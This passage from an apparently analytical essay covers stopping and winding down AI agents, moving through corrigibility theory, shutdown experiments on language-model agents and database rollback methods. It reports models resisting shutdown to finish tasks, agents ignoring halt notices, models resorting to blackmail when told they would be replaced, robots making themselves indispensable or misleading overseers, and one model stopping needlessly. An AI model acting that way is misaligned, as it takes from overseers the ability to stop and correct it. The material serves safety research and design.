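Designers could avoid this by scoring the patient's condition at the deadline, for example by a surgeon's estimate of how long the patient could wait. The robot would then have a reason to leave the patient stable but none to continue, since nothing it did after the deadline could change that score. If they scored the patient's survival over the following week instead, the robot would again have a reason to stay on or to leave a helper behind. Even scoring the patient's condition at the deadline could give the robot a reason to interfere with the clock or mislead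 the surgeon, so both the clock and the surgeon's information should be independent of the robot.

The designers also need to set the deadline before the robot chooses its plan. If the hospital allowed each plan as much time as it needed to wind down, the robot could get a long wind-down by choosing a plan that was hard to stop. If every plan had a limit of ten minutes, the robot would have to reject any plan it couldn't make safe in that time.

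A short list of permitted actions would limit what the robot could do with the time. It might be allowed to clamp, stitch, cover the wound and call for help, but not to make new cuts or start new software. This would prevent it from finishing the operation and calling that making the patient safe. The list might omit something an unusual patient needs. The robot could also repeat a permitted action too often, so the list works best with a deadline.

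A separate system could carry out the wind-down, so that less depended on the robot's judgement. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that the environment agents run in keep its own records of the tasks they start, delegate or schedule, and of the permissions they use. Agents must not be able to alter these records or the shutdown controls. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops.

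In surgery, the replacement might be a simple controller that holds the clamp in place until a surgeon arrives. But if the replacement must take over before the agent stops, the agent can't be stopped until a replacement is ready. An agent that wanted to continue could make itself hard to replace, for instance by keeping poor notes. The operator therefore needs a hard stop in reserve for when the deadline passes or the replacement fails.

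### A stop that nobody dares to order

A hard stop is useful only if somebody is willing to order it. Suppose the robot starts behaving oddly halfway through an operation, and the surgeon in charge estimates that letting it continue is worth −500. On the fast plan, stopping is worth −1,000, so the surgeon sensibly lets it carry on. On the staged plan, stopping is worth 0, so the surgeon stops the robot and the patient is 500 points better off than if it had continued. The robot would have obeyed in both cases and did not interfere with the button in either, but the button is useless on the fast plan because stopping would do more harm than continuing.

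*Human Control* describes this as a loophole because an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The paper combines three conditions to close it. H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the agent and any agents it has set up have shut down. U is the human's utility, and U_{S=0} is what that utility would be if the agent were shut down.

- *Obedience:* the agent is certain to shut down if the human requests it, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
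- *Vigilance:* the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, E[U] is less than E[U_{S=0}].
- *Caution:* shutting the agent down has non-negative expected utility for the human, or E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. The paper proves that such an agent gives the human non-negative expected utility. When shutdown would be better than continuing, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The human's expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent always shut down, which caution guarantees is at least zero.

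The fast plan shows what happens without caution. The robot is obedient, and the surgeon is vigilant because −500 is not less than −1,000. The first part of the proof still holds, but it guarantees only that the patient's outcome is no worse than −1,000.

A standard that compares an agent only with its own shutdown can miss this problem. *Human Control* also examines *non-obstruction*, which requires that people do at least as well with the agent as they would by shutting it down, even if their wishes change. The paper proves that non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience and vigilance, provided that the changes don't make the human less vigilant. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so a robot that has made shutdown disastrous passes easily, because people only have to do as well with it as they would after that disaster.

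The same paper's proofs about existing designs assume caution rather than derive it. For utility indifference, Proposition 16 assumes that every policy available to the agent is cautious, and the fast plan breaks this condition. For causal indifference, Proposition 17 assumes caution only of the policies that the design selects, at least when the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, so the robot may have a fast plan available as long as it doesn't choose it.

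Carey and Everitt propose a more direct algorithm, which maximises the agent's reward subject to all three conditions. It would reject the fast plan however unlikely a stop was, because caution depends on what would happen if the agent were shut down, not on how likely that is. When the chance of a stop is below 1 in 1,001, the fast plan is slightly better for the patient, but a cautious robot still won't use it.

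Carey and Everitt's definition leaves two choices to the designers. The first is which outcome counts as zero utility, which they treat as the minimum the human requires. For a patient who will die without surgery, it would make sense to set zero at the result of not operating, since otherwise the robot might never be allowed to begin. The second is whether to apply caution to the whole operation or to each moment. An operation could be safe to stop on average but disastrous to stop during one ten-minute stretch, when the robot would be indispensable. Carey and Everitt note that a long task can be modelled as a series of separate shutdown problems, so designers could require caution in each one.

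Carey and Everitt acknowledge a deeper difficulty, which is that caution and vigilance both refer to the human's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could build an agent to maximise it and would need a stop button much less. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating caution with attainable utility preservation or a reward for future tasks, but both measure what the agent could still do, not what people could do without it.

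The difficulty is less serious for a narrow job. To judge whether the robot is cautious, a hospital needs to know which states a patient can safely wait in, and surgeons know a good deal about that. The hospital doesn't need a complete account of what people value. For a general-purpose agent that might move a database one day and negotiate a contract the next, perhaps nobody can supply even this limited knowledge in advance.

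A robot could also exploit the surgeon's reluctance to interrupt it. At a 5% chance of a stop, a plain expected utility maximiser would choose the staged plan, which is worth 94.05 to it. But it may put the chance much lower for the fast plan if it expects the surgeon to be too worried about the patient to interrupt. Below about 0.54%, the fast plan is worth more than 94.05, so the robot switches to it. The prospect of a terrible aftermath then protects the robot from interruption, even though the robot gives that aftermath full weight. Causal indifference and Neutrality+ avoid this because the robot's choice of plan can't change the weight it gives to a stop.

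### Robots that defer because they are unsure

The designs so far have treated the button as a possible interruption, but a press can also give the agent useful information. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that wants whatever its human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows the action's value but the robot doesn't, and switching off is worth 0.

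Suppose the robot thinks its proposed action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If the robot waits, a rational human will permit the good action and block the bad one, so the expected value is 9. The robot gains 5 points by leaving its off-switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot distinguishes a press of the off-switch from a lightning strike because it treats the press as evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

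Their model leaves out the aftermath, because switching off is always worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also uses 0. This is reasonable when the robot hasn't started. Now suppose the robot is halfway through an operation and thinks there is a 95% chance that all is well and a 5% chance of a fault that only the surgeon can detect. If there is a fault, continuing is worth −500 on either plan, while stopping is worth −1,000 on the fast plan and 0 on the staged plan.

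| | Robot ignores the surgeon | Robot defers to a surgeon who makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 70 | 70 |
| Staged plan | 69.05 | 94.05 |

Deferring gains nothing on the fast plan, because the surgeon would let even a faulty robot continue, but it gains 25 points on the staged plan. A robot that understood this before the operation would choose the staged plan because it makes the surgeon's advice useful. Uncertainty can therefore give a robot a reason to prepare for a stop as well as to accept one. A robot certain of its own judgement would choose the fast plan, because it would expect 100 from that plan and 99 from the staged one.

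These results depend on the surgeon being right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery school, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, they derive a formula for its incentive to defer:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

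Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance, which measures the robot's uncertainty. The slope is how much more likely the human is to permit an action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when Δ is positive. It is more willing to defer when it is more uncertain, and less willing when the human's choices have little to do with the action's value.

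The worse the aftermath of a shutdown, the more harm a mistaken stop does, and the less reason the robot has to defer to people who make mistakes. Suppose the surgeon always decides correctly when there is a fault but sometimes stops a robot that is working well. On the fast plan, each mistaken stop loses 1,100 points and deferring has no benefit, so the robot does better to bypass a surgeon who ever makes this mistake. On the staged plan, a mistaken stop loses only 99 points, and the robot should defer as long as the surgeon stops fewer than about 27% of fault-free operations.

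Later work also found that uncertainty is essential when people are fallible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that learns what a human wants from the preferences the human communicates. The robot never disables its off switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch working only if it represents its own uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds that people can look irrational when they choose between options they can't compare. For example, surgeons who can't rank a scar against an hour's delay might choose differently on different days, and a robot could wrongly conclude that their judgement was poor.

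Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justified was less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn what humans want in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

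Other failures come from mistakes in how the robot models people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes cases where programming errors in the robot's model of human values remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. This is a serious weakness because such errors are among the main reasons for having a shutdown button. In an example from *Human Control*, a robot distorts its operator's report of what they want, expecting to work out their true wish from the distorted report. If its model of the operator is wrong, the result is worth −2/3 to the operator, compared with 2/3 if the robot had followed the undistorted report.

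*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises two further objections. The off-switch result assumes that the agent is already trying to maximise a human's utility function, and building such an agent is a difficult open problem. The result may also fail when the human has only partial information. A surgeon watching through a camera may not know that the robot is holding an artery closed. If the robot does know, it has good reason to doubt an order to stop. It would be better for the robot to tell the surgeon before anyone needs to give the order.

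### Complying once asked

Thorstad questions whether a preference for continuing is as worrying as Thornley's theorem suggests. He describes a dog that picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but once its owner has spoken, it would rather drop it. In the same way, an agent might prefer to keep working, yet prefer to shut down once somebody asks it to.

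Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a human may request shutdown before the agent decides whether to interfere with the button. A request is evidence of danger, but an agent that cares about human wishes can also care about the request itself. Such an agent would violate Thornley's condition that the agent not care about tampering in itself.

Whether the request is strong enough evidence to justify stopping depends on the aftermath. Suppose again that a fault makes continuing worth −500. On the staged plan, the robot should prefer to stop once the request convinces it that the chance of a fault is above about 17%. On the fast plan, it should prefer to continue even if it is certain there is a fault, because continuing is worth −500 and stopping is worth −1,000. Thorstad's argument is stronger for the much larger dangers that mainly concern him. If a fault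 could do damage worth −1,000,000, a robot on the fast plan should stop once it thinks the chance of a fault is above about 0.11%.

Respect for human wishes would also have to be strong enough to outweigh the robot's reason to resist. A robot that is sure it is working well would have to count defiance as a loss of more than 1,100 points on the fast plan, but only more than 99 on the staged plan. Thornley would add that nobody can yet measure how strong such an attitude is in a trained system. Thorstad replies that an agent may often fail to do what people want without being so indifferent to them that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do as he wishes but won't eat him. This is a fair point about catastrophe, but it is less reassuring in surgery, where the robot might defy the surgeon precisely because it cares about the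 patient.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes avoiding such comparisons by giving the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*. The agent would rank any action that complies with the instruction above any that doesn't, however much good disobeying might do. A dictionary orders words the same way, putting every word that begins with A before every word that begins with B, whatever letters follow.

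Giving shutdown instructions lexical priority over the patient's welfare would be dangerous if the only instruction were "stop immediately", because the patient's condition could never justify a delay. It works better if the instruction is "make the patient safe and stop within ten minutes". Many actions comply with that, and the robot can choose the one best for the patient. The operator can keep a separate hard stop for emergencies. But lexical priority governs only how the robot responds to an instruction, so the robot could still choose a plan that discourages people from giving one.

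Thorstad's other point, that the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances, also supports having two kinds of stop, a hard stop and a wind-down. A robot that is poisoning the patient should stop at once, but one that is only slow should close the wound first. If the robot decides which case applies, it can use its concern for the patient to argue against nearly any order to stop. The operator should therefore choose the kind of stop, and the robot should supply information but have no veto.

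### When the concern is harmless

A robot can care about the aftermath without resisting shutdown if four conditions hold:

- **It can't change the weight it gives to being stopped.** It then has no reason to prevent the signal or to choose a plan that frightens people out of sending it.
- **People can accept a stop at every moment of its plan.** The surgeons must have judged that the patient could safely wait where the robot is, or that the robot could reach such a point within the time allowed.
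- **Compliance comes first once the signal arrives.** The patient's condition helps the robot to choose between ways of stopping, but never between stopping and carrying on.
- **Something outside the robot ends the wind-down.** The robot can't extend the deadline, add to the permitted actions or block the hard stop.

A hospital can test the resting points and the deadline by interrupting the robot at random moments on a simulator. Testing whether the robot would leave its shutdown button alone is harder. A robot that interferes with the button only when a patient's life seems to be at stake may never do so in a test, particularly if it can tell that the patient isn't real.

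## Experiments that stop language-model agents in mid-task

A fair test of the surgical robot would record whether it stopped and what condition the patient was in afterwards. Such tests are easier to run on language-model agents, because researchers can copy and reset the files, servers and websites the agents work on. In most experiments so far, researchers have recorded only whether the agent stopped. The few who examined half-finished work did not give the agent a stop signal.

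### Shutdown partway through a list of problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, who reviews the experiment, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

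Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they added that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the current task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad points out that the remaining problem was largely confined to one model out of thirteen, on a task that couldn't cause anyone significant harm. The experiment also couldn't test how well a model stops, because the worst an obedient model could leave behind was an unfinished list of maths problems.

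*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports a similar test at Google DeepMind in which the model had a little more to lose. It had to collect problems until it received the message "Done" and then submit all its answers together. The third problem came with a notice that asking for another would shut the model down, so continuing as instructed meant losing the answers it already had. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of the test.

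| Version of the test | Model obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message came | 84% |
| Instruction that complying took precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same instruction, with a warning that a newer model would replace this one | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

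The two strongest instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a model as obedient only if it obeyed at once. Any other action was a failure, including saving its answers or submitting them early, which many users would want an assistant to do before the computer shut down. So an agent that saved its work got the same score as one that tried to disable the shutdown. When the model disobeyed despite the advance warning, it always wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress. Some of the disobedience may therefore have come from concern about what the shutdown would leave behind.

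The instruction that produced full compliance worked by telling the model, in effect, not to worry about the maths. This is harmless when the only loss is a few answers, but the same instruction could lead an agent to leave a database half migrated. Much like utility indifference, it would secure obedience by removing the agent's reason to care about unfinished work.

### A drive to finish or an unclear instruction

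Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the resistance to ambiguity about whether the instruction to solve the problems or the instruction to allow shutdown took priority. In a third of the disobedient runs without a warning, the model's reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The share was 89% in the disobedient runs with a warning, though there were fewer of these. In the comments under the post, one of the team compared this to an escape room, where a player told that picking up a key will end the game may mistake the announcement for a clue.

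Some readers were not persuaded. One replied that if a teacher told you to take a quiz and to let anybody who asked have your pen, you wouldn't hide the pen. Another argued that the model had worked out that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. On this view, the added instruction suppresses one bad result of the reasoning but leaves the reasoning in place. A member of the team answered that the distinction still matters, because a goal the user sets in the instructions is much easier to limit than one the model carries from task to task.

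The two explanations are compatible. Ambiguity explains why the wording has such a large effect, but not why models so often resolved the ambiguity by continuing the task. All three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested complied every time when they had nothing left to finish, which points to the unfinished task as the cause. Schlatter and colleagues name the same cause in the title of their paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Grok 4's 67% rate is hard to attribute to ambiguity alone, since the instruction covered the exact conflict the model faced. But Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried both in their set-up, so small differences in phrasing clearly matter.

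A third possibility is a wish to survive, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild one could be present. One reader cited an Anthropic experiment in which models learned that a newer system would replace them. Most resorted to blackmail, even though they had no stated goal and the newer system had the same aims. Anthropic could not determine how much of this behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

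The cause matters for the design of a wind-down. If the trouble is mostly ambiguity, an operator can fix it by saying in advance what the agent should do with unfinished work, but such an instruction may not be enough if the trouble is mostly a drive to finish. None of these tests included a wind-down, so the results can't settle the question.

### A halt during a server check

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a more practical job. Each had to log in to a server, check its disk space, memory, workload and busiest programs, and write a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice to stop, issue no further commands, and report what it had done. The notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. The main test used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are old models, so the experiment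 is more useful as a test of method than as a guide to current agents.

Neither model stopped in any of 40 runs. They issued about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. They never mentioned the notice in the 20 runs where it came with the command's output, and always mentioned it in the 20 where it came as a message, but only after finishing the check. This fits Biyani and colleagues' finding that some agents kept working after verifying a stop request. Munirathinam then repeated the first arrangement with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped in 16 of 20 runs, and with GPT-4o-mini, which stopped in none.

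Munirathinam also tested whether agents would withdraw if they saw a similar notice at login, before they had done any work. The table compares the three models that took both tests. For the mid-task test, it uses the runs in which the notice came with the command's output.

| Model | Withdrew before starting | Stopped in mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | none |
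| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Munirathinam concludes that a request to stop has less effect once an agent has started work. The results for the OpenAI models strongly support this, and they fit the advice in *Claude's Constitution* to raise doubts before a task begins. But Gemini stopped more often in mid-task than it withdrew at the start, although 20 runs of each are too few to conclude much from the difference.

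Another difficulty is deciding what counts as stopping. Munirathinam's written standard allows an agent that receives a halt to complete the minimal step needed to leave a safe state, but the experiment counted any further command as a failure to stop. This is reasonable for a server check, where the agent only reads information and has nothing to make safe. In a database migration, however, it would penalise an agent for putting the records back in order. Munirathinam acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish an agent that is winding down gracefully from one that is ignoring the halt, though finishing the whole task would violate the standard in either case.

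The login tests had already shown that counting commands could misclassify a run. Four agents running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, each ran one command, then declined to go further and reported the notice. A simple count would have recorded all four as refusing to withdraw, so Munirathinam judged the runs by what the agents wrote and did. Only the runs with no halt revealed another scoring error. The program that detected acknowledgements searched for the word "recuse", which was also part of the test account's name, so it recorded an agent as acknowledging a notice that nobody had sent.

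### Cutting the agent off

Because requests to stop were unreliable, Munirathinam also tested a program that watched the results coming back to the agent and ended the run as soon as the halt notice appeared. On a simulated task, the program stopped all 120 runs with a halt notice across six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1, and none of the 60 runs without one. This result was expected if the program worked, because the model didn't control whether the run stopped. When the same models only received the request, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's.

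Without the cut-off, the agents took 195 actions after the halt. Munirathinam describes these as the harm that a reliable stop prevents. That may be right for a compromised agent, but in a task with lasting effects, the cut-off might also have prevented actions that would have closed a file or restored a service.

A hard stop can also leave a mess in the software that runs the agent. This software, called a *harness*, passes the model's commands to other programs and returns the results. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists several ways for a stop to go wrong there:

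- If the stop comes just after a run has taken a lock, which keeps other programs away from something it is using, but before the run is ready to handle stop signals, the command keeps running and the lock stays in place.
- If a request for the user's approval is still on the screen after the stop, clicking "Allow" carries out the step.
- If the stop closes an approval request, the harness tells the model that the user denied it, which is false and could mislead the model when work resumes.

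The proposed test stops the agent in each phase of its work, including before it contacts the model, while the model is answering, while it waits for approval, and while a tool is running. Because some faults depend on exact timing, the tester repeats two of these phases thirty times. The tester then checks that no new action has begun and no program is still running. Unlike the shutdown experiments, this test looks for something the agent has left behind. But it checks only the harness, so an agent could pass if all its programs had closed properly but left a customer's records half-written.

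### Changing the instruction

Operators may want to redirect an agent without ending its work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility to include the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested redirection on 165 web tasks, such as using a map, shopping online or editing a shared coding project. The agent's actions can permanently change these sites. About 60% of the way through a task, the user sends a message that adds a missing detail, corrects a mistake or withdraws a requirement. The agent continues from wherever it is, and the researchers score it on the final version of the request.

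When the message added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks, the most of the six models, and Mistral Large 3 completed 36, the fewest. In a harder version, where the user sent three messages of mixed kinds, Opus completed 41.8% of tasks and Mistral 13.9%. Most models did better with each message, since each contained information they needed. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse after the third message than after the second. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, though the drop was only one task.

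An agent can fail to update its earlier work to match a new instruction. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user changed the starting point to a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the form and had the site recalculate the route.

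Zou and colleagues say that capable agents often make this kind of mistake, but they don't count how often. Their results give only an upper limit. After a detail was added mid-task, the models failed between 45% and 78% of tasks, but those figures include failures for any reason, and many of the tasks may have been too hard. The scoring could also miss some leftovers because it checks whether the agent met the final request. An agent might pass without undoing something it had done under the old request.

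### Pausing and waiting for clearance

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to defining a good stop. Its 1,072 test scenarios for agents, written with help from language models, include 67 about interruption. In these, an agent runs a simulated job such as moving warehouse stock, dispensing medication or operating construction equipment. Before a queued step, the agent receives a clear order to stop or pause. Another model, playing a user, then presses it to carry on, for example because the job is nearly done.

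In the safe response, the agent stops making changes, holds or cancels the queued steps, saves a checkpoint, reports that it has paused, and waits for explicit clearance before it resumes. The scoring is less strict than this, with a judge model marking a run unsafe if the agent carries on, publishes results or resumes without clearance. Saving a checkpoint is allowed but not required, so an agent that just stops will pass.

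Jia and colleagues tested twelve models, with 134 interruption runs for each. One of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick, marked 12.3% of these runs unsafe on average, the lowest rate among the sixteen kinds of risk in the study. Most of the failures came from Llama 3.3 70B, which failed in 91% of its runs. Without it, the average would be about 5%. Doubao-Seed-1.6 failed in about a quarter of its runs, and the other ten models each failed in fewer than a tenth. Three of those ten, GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, never failed.

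GPT-4o-mini failed in only 7.5% of these runs, but it never stopped during Munirathinam's server check. One likely reason is that Jia and colleagues gave their agents tools for pausing work and holding queued steps, while Munirathinam's agents could only run more commands or write their summary. If so, designers might get better stops just by giving agents a proper way to stop. The contrast is also a reason not to treat any one of these rates as a fixed property of a model.

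The same judge found unsafe behavior far more often in two related categories, marking about 85% of runs unsafe in each. One tested whether other people could later work out what the agent had done and why, and the other tested whether the agent changed course when somebody corrected it. The two Claude models that never failed an interruption failed more than 80% of the correction scenarios. An agent that stops when told to may therefore still give poor information to whoever takes over, or carry on with the old plan when it restarts.

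These verdicts are not exact. When people reviewed a sample of runs from all the categories, they agreed with the study's main judge, GPT-5.4, in 78% of comparisons, and with one another in 80%. A model with a low failure rate may still stop too readily. In another sample covering every kind of risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or stopped in 26% of runs even though a safe way forward was available, compared with an average of 9% for all twelve models.

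More seriously, the criteria treat a pause as safe whenever it comes. They would pass an agent that paused a crane with its load in the air or stopped dispensing medication halfway through a patient's dose. The simulated tools record whether the agent changed something after the order, but the judge isn't asked whether anyone could safely leave things as they were.

### What an abrupt stop leaves in the code

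Saving the files may not be enough for work to resume well. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had coding agents begin one task, work on four other unfinished tasks from the same project, and then return to the first. Each task had its own folder, which stayed exactly as the agent had left it, but the seven agents solved an average of 11.5 percentage points fewer of the 200 tasks than when they worked without switching. The drops ranged from 6 to 15 points. The agents confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of their progress. Adding a program that picked out the relevant history and kept short progress notes raised completion by 5.5 to 15.5 points in one coding tool. Nobody stopped these agents in the middle of a step, so the losses came from resuming alone.

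In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen model as it worked on 75 programming tasks. They froze the code after the model's first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, which gave them 181 interrupted states. In 110 of these, the problem was still unsolved. In 61, the agent had already solved it, so the stop had done no harm. In the other 10, or about 6%, the agent had broken something that worked before it began.

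That 6% is the closest these experiments come to a measured rate of damage from a hard stop, but it applies only to stops at those chosen moments, not at random times. The damage had no consequences because nobody was using the code, but any of those ten states might have been an emergency on a live payment system.

KC and Budathoki then gave each interrupted state to a second agent. Some received only the files, while others also received a full log of the first agent's work, a written summary, or notes with fixed headings. The table shows how many tasks the second agents solved and, in brackets, the median number of recorded actions and results it took them.

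| Second agent | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

The extra information saved a good deal of work in every case. It had less effect on the number of tasks solved, and the small gains that Qwen and Gemma got from notes could be due to chance. The overall success rates are also inflated because they include tasks that the first agent had already solved. Of the 110 tasks it had not solved, the second agents completed 14% to 24% with the files alone and 24% to 28% with the most helpful extra information.

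The full log did best on both measures for all three models. This matters for hard stops because the log requires no wind-down or cooperation from the agent, as long as the surrounding software keeps it. However, the log made the second agent's opening instructions about 87,000 characters long, compared with 10,000 for the notes, and a person in a hurry would find the notes much easier to use.

### What a fuller test would record

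Researchers could combine these methods without much new equipment. They could give an agent a copy of a working database to reorganise, send a stop signal at random moments, and include some runs with no signal. When the signal came, the software would cut the agent off at once in some runs and, in others, allow it a short wind-down with a fixed limit and a list of permitted actions. The researchers would then check whether the database still worked, whether any locks or programs remained, and how much effort a successor needed to continue. They would record separately whether the agent had used the wind-down to make the database safe or to continue the task.

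The same test could also let the agent choose between a faster method and one that is safer to interrupt, a choice missing from the DReST experiments. Experimenters could vary the stated chance of a stop to see whether the agent prepares for one, then let the agent influence that chance to see whether its concern for the database gives it a reason to resist being stopped.

None of these experiments tested whether the agent would reverse what it had done when asked, so the researchers could add that test. An agent that stops promptly may already have sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file, yet it would get a perfect score if the experiment counted only the commands it ran after being told to stop.

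The stop signal would need to look ordinary. Gemini often suspected that a dramatic shutdown notice was part of a puzzle, and an agent that thinks it is in a puzzle may act as if the database isn't real.

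## Checkpoints, rollback and undo in software

When an agent changes a database, the surrounding software can do much of the cleanup after a stop, whether or not the agent cooperates. Engineers developed the methods for this to handle computer crashes, which happen without warning and leave unfinished work in much the same state as a hard stop does.

Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, and an agent is moving their records to a new format while the website stays open. The agent converts each record, which gives the customer a new account number, and then emails the customer that number. Somebody stops the agent when it has finished 4,000 customers and written half of the next record. A program that expects the old format now fails on 4,001 records, and one that expects the new format fails on 6,000. If the company goes back to the old format, 4,000 customers will have an email with the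 wrong account number.

### All or nothing

The company could have made the whole migration a single *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes how a database can do this with a log. In *write-ahead logging*, before changing an item, the database records its old and new values in storage that survives a crash. If the agent stops partway through, the database works backwards through the log and restores each old value. If the agent finishes, the database adds a final entry, the *commit*. From then on the changes stand, and the database can use the log to redo any that a crash destroys.

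A crash can also interrupt the recovery. Mohan, Haderle and colleagues at IBM designed ARIES, a method that handles this. After a crash, ARIES first repeats every logged change that is missing from the database, including changes from unfinished transactions, and then undoes those transactions. Each page of the database stores the number of the last log entry applied to it, so the software can check which changes are already there. ARIES also logs the undoing, so after a second crash the software can determine which changes it had already undone.

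Gray compares a log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance. The string let Theseus retrace his steps, but it could not undo his killing of the Minotaur. Gray calls a computer system's irreversible actions *real* actions, and gives the examples of dispensing cash and moving an aeroplane's wing. A transaction has to delay real actions until it commits. The system would therefore keep the agent's emails in the log and send them only after all 10,000 conversions had succeeded. Each email would have a number so that, if a crash interrupted the sending, the system could discard duplicates when it restarted.

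With this arrangement, if the operator stops the agent after 4,000 customers, the database is left entirely in the old format and nobody has received an email. The agent isn't needed for the clean-up, so the operator can stop it immediately.

But a transaction has to hide its changes from everyone else until it commits, usually by locking the records. A customer whose record the agent converted in the first minute couldn't change their address until the agent had finished the last one. When Gray was writing, a typical transaction lasted a second or two. Larger transactions also cause more *deadlocks*, in which two transactions each wait for the other. Their frequency rises with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the number of records in each transaction makes deadlocks about sixteen times as common. Stopping the agent at customer 9,999 would also discard nearly all its work.

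### Smaller steps that can be cancelled

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, relax the all-or-nothing rule for long jobs. A *saga* consists of ordinary transactions T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. Each also has a *compensating action*, C1, C2 and so on, that cancels its effect. The system guarantees that it will run one of these two sequences:

- T1, T2, …, Tn
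- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Either the job finishes or the system cancels the completed steps in reverse order. Suppose the agent is converting customer records in 100 batches of 100 and is stopped early in batch 41. The database uses its log to undo batch 41, including the half-written record, and then runs C40, C39 and so on back to C1 to cancel the earlier batches.

A compensating action undoes the agent's change but keeps later changes, which restoring a saved copy would erase. If a customer changed their address after the agent converted their record, restoring the old record would wipe out the new address, so the compensating action has to translate the current record back into the old format. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, cancelling a booking should subtract one from the current number of reservations rather than restore the earlier number, because other people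 may have booked seats since.

If the system saved a checkpoint after batch 40, it can also go forwards, resuming at batch 41 and finishing the job. Which direction is better depends on why somebody pressed the button. If the server was overloaded, the company will want to keep the 40 good batches. If the agent was putting postcodes in the wrong field, going forwards would spread the error. Going backwards has a risk too, because an agent that misunderstands the records may also have written faulty compensating actions. The log of old values is safer in this respect because the database writes it instead of the agent.

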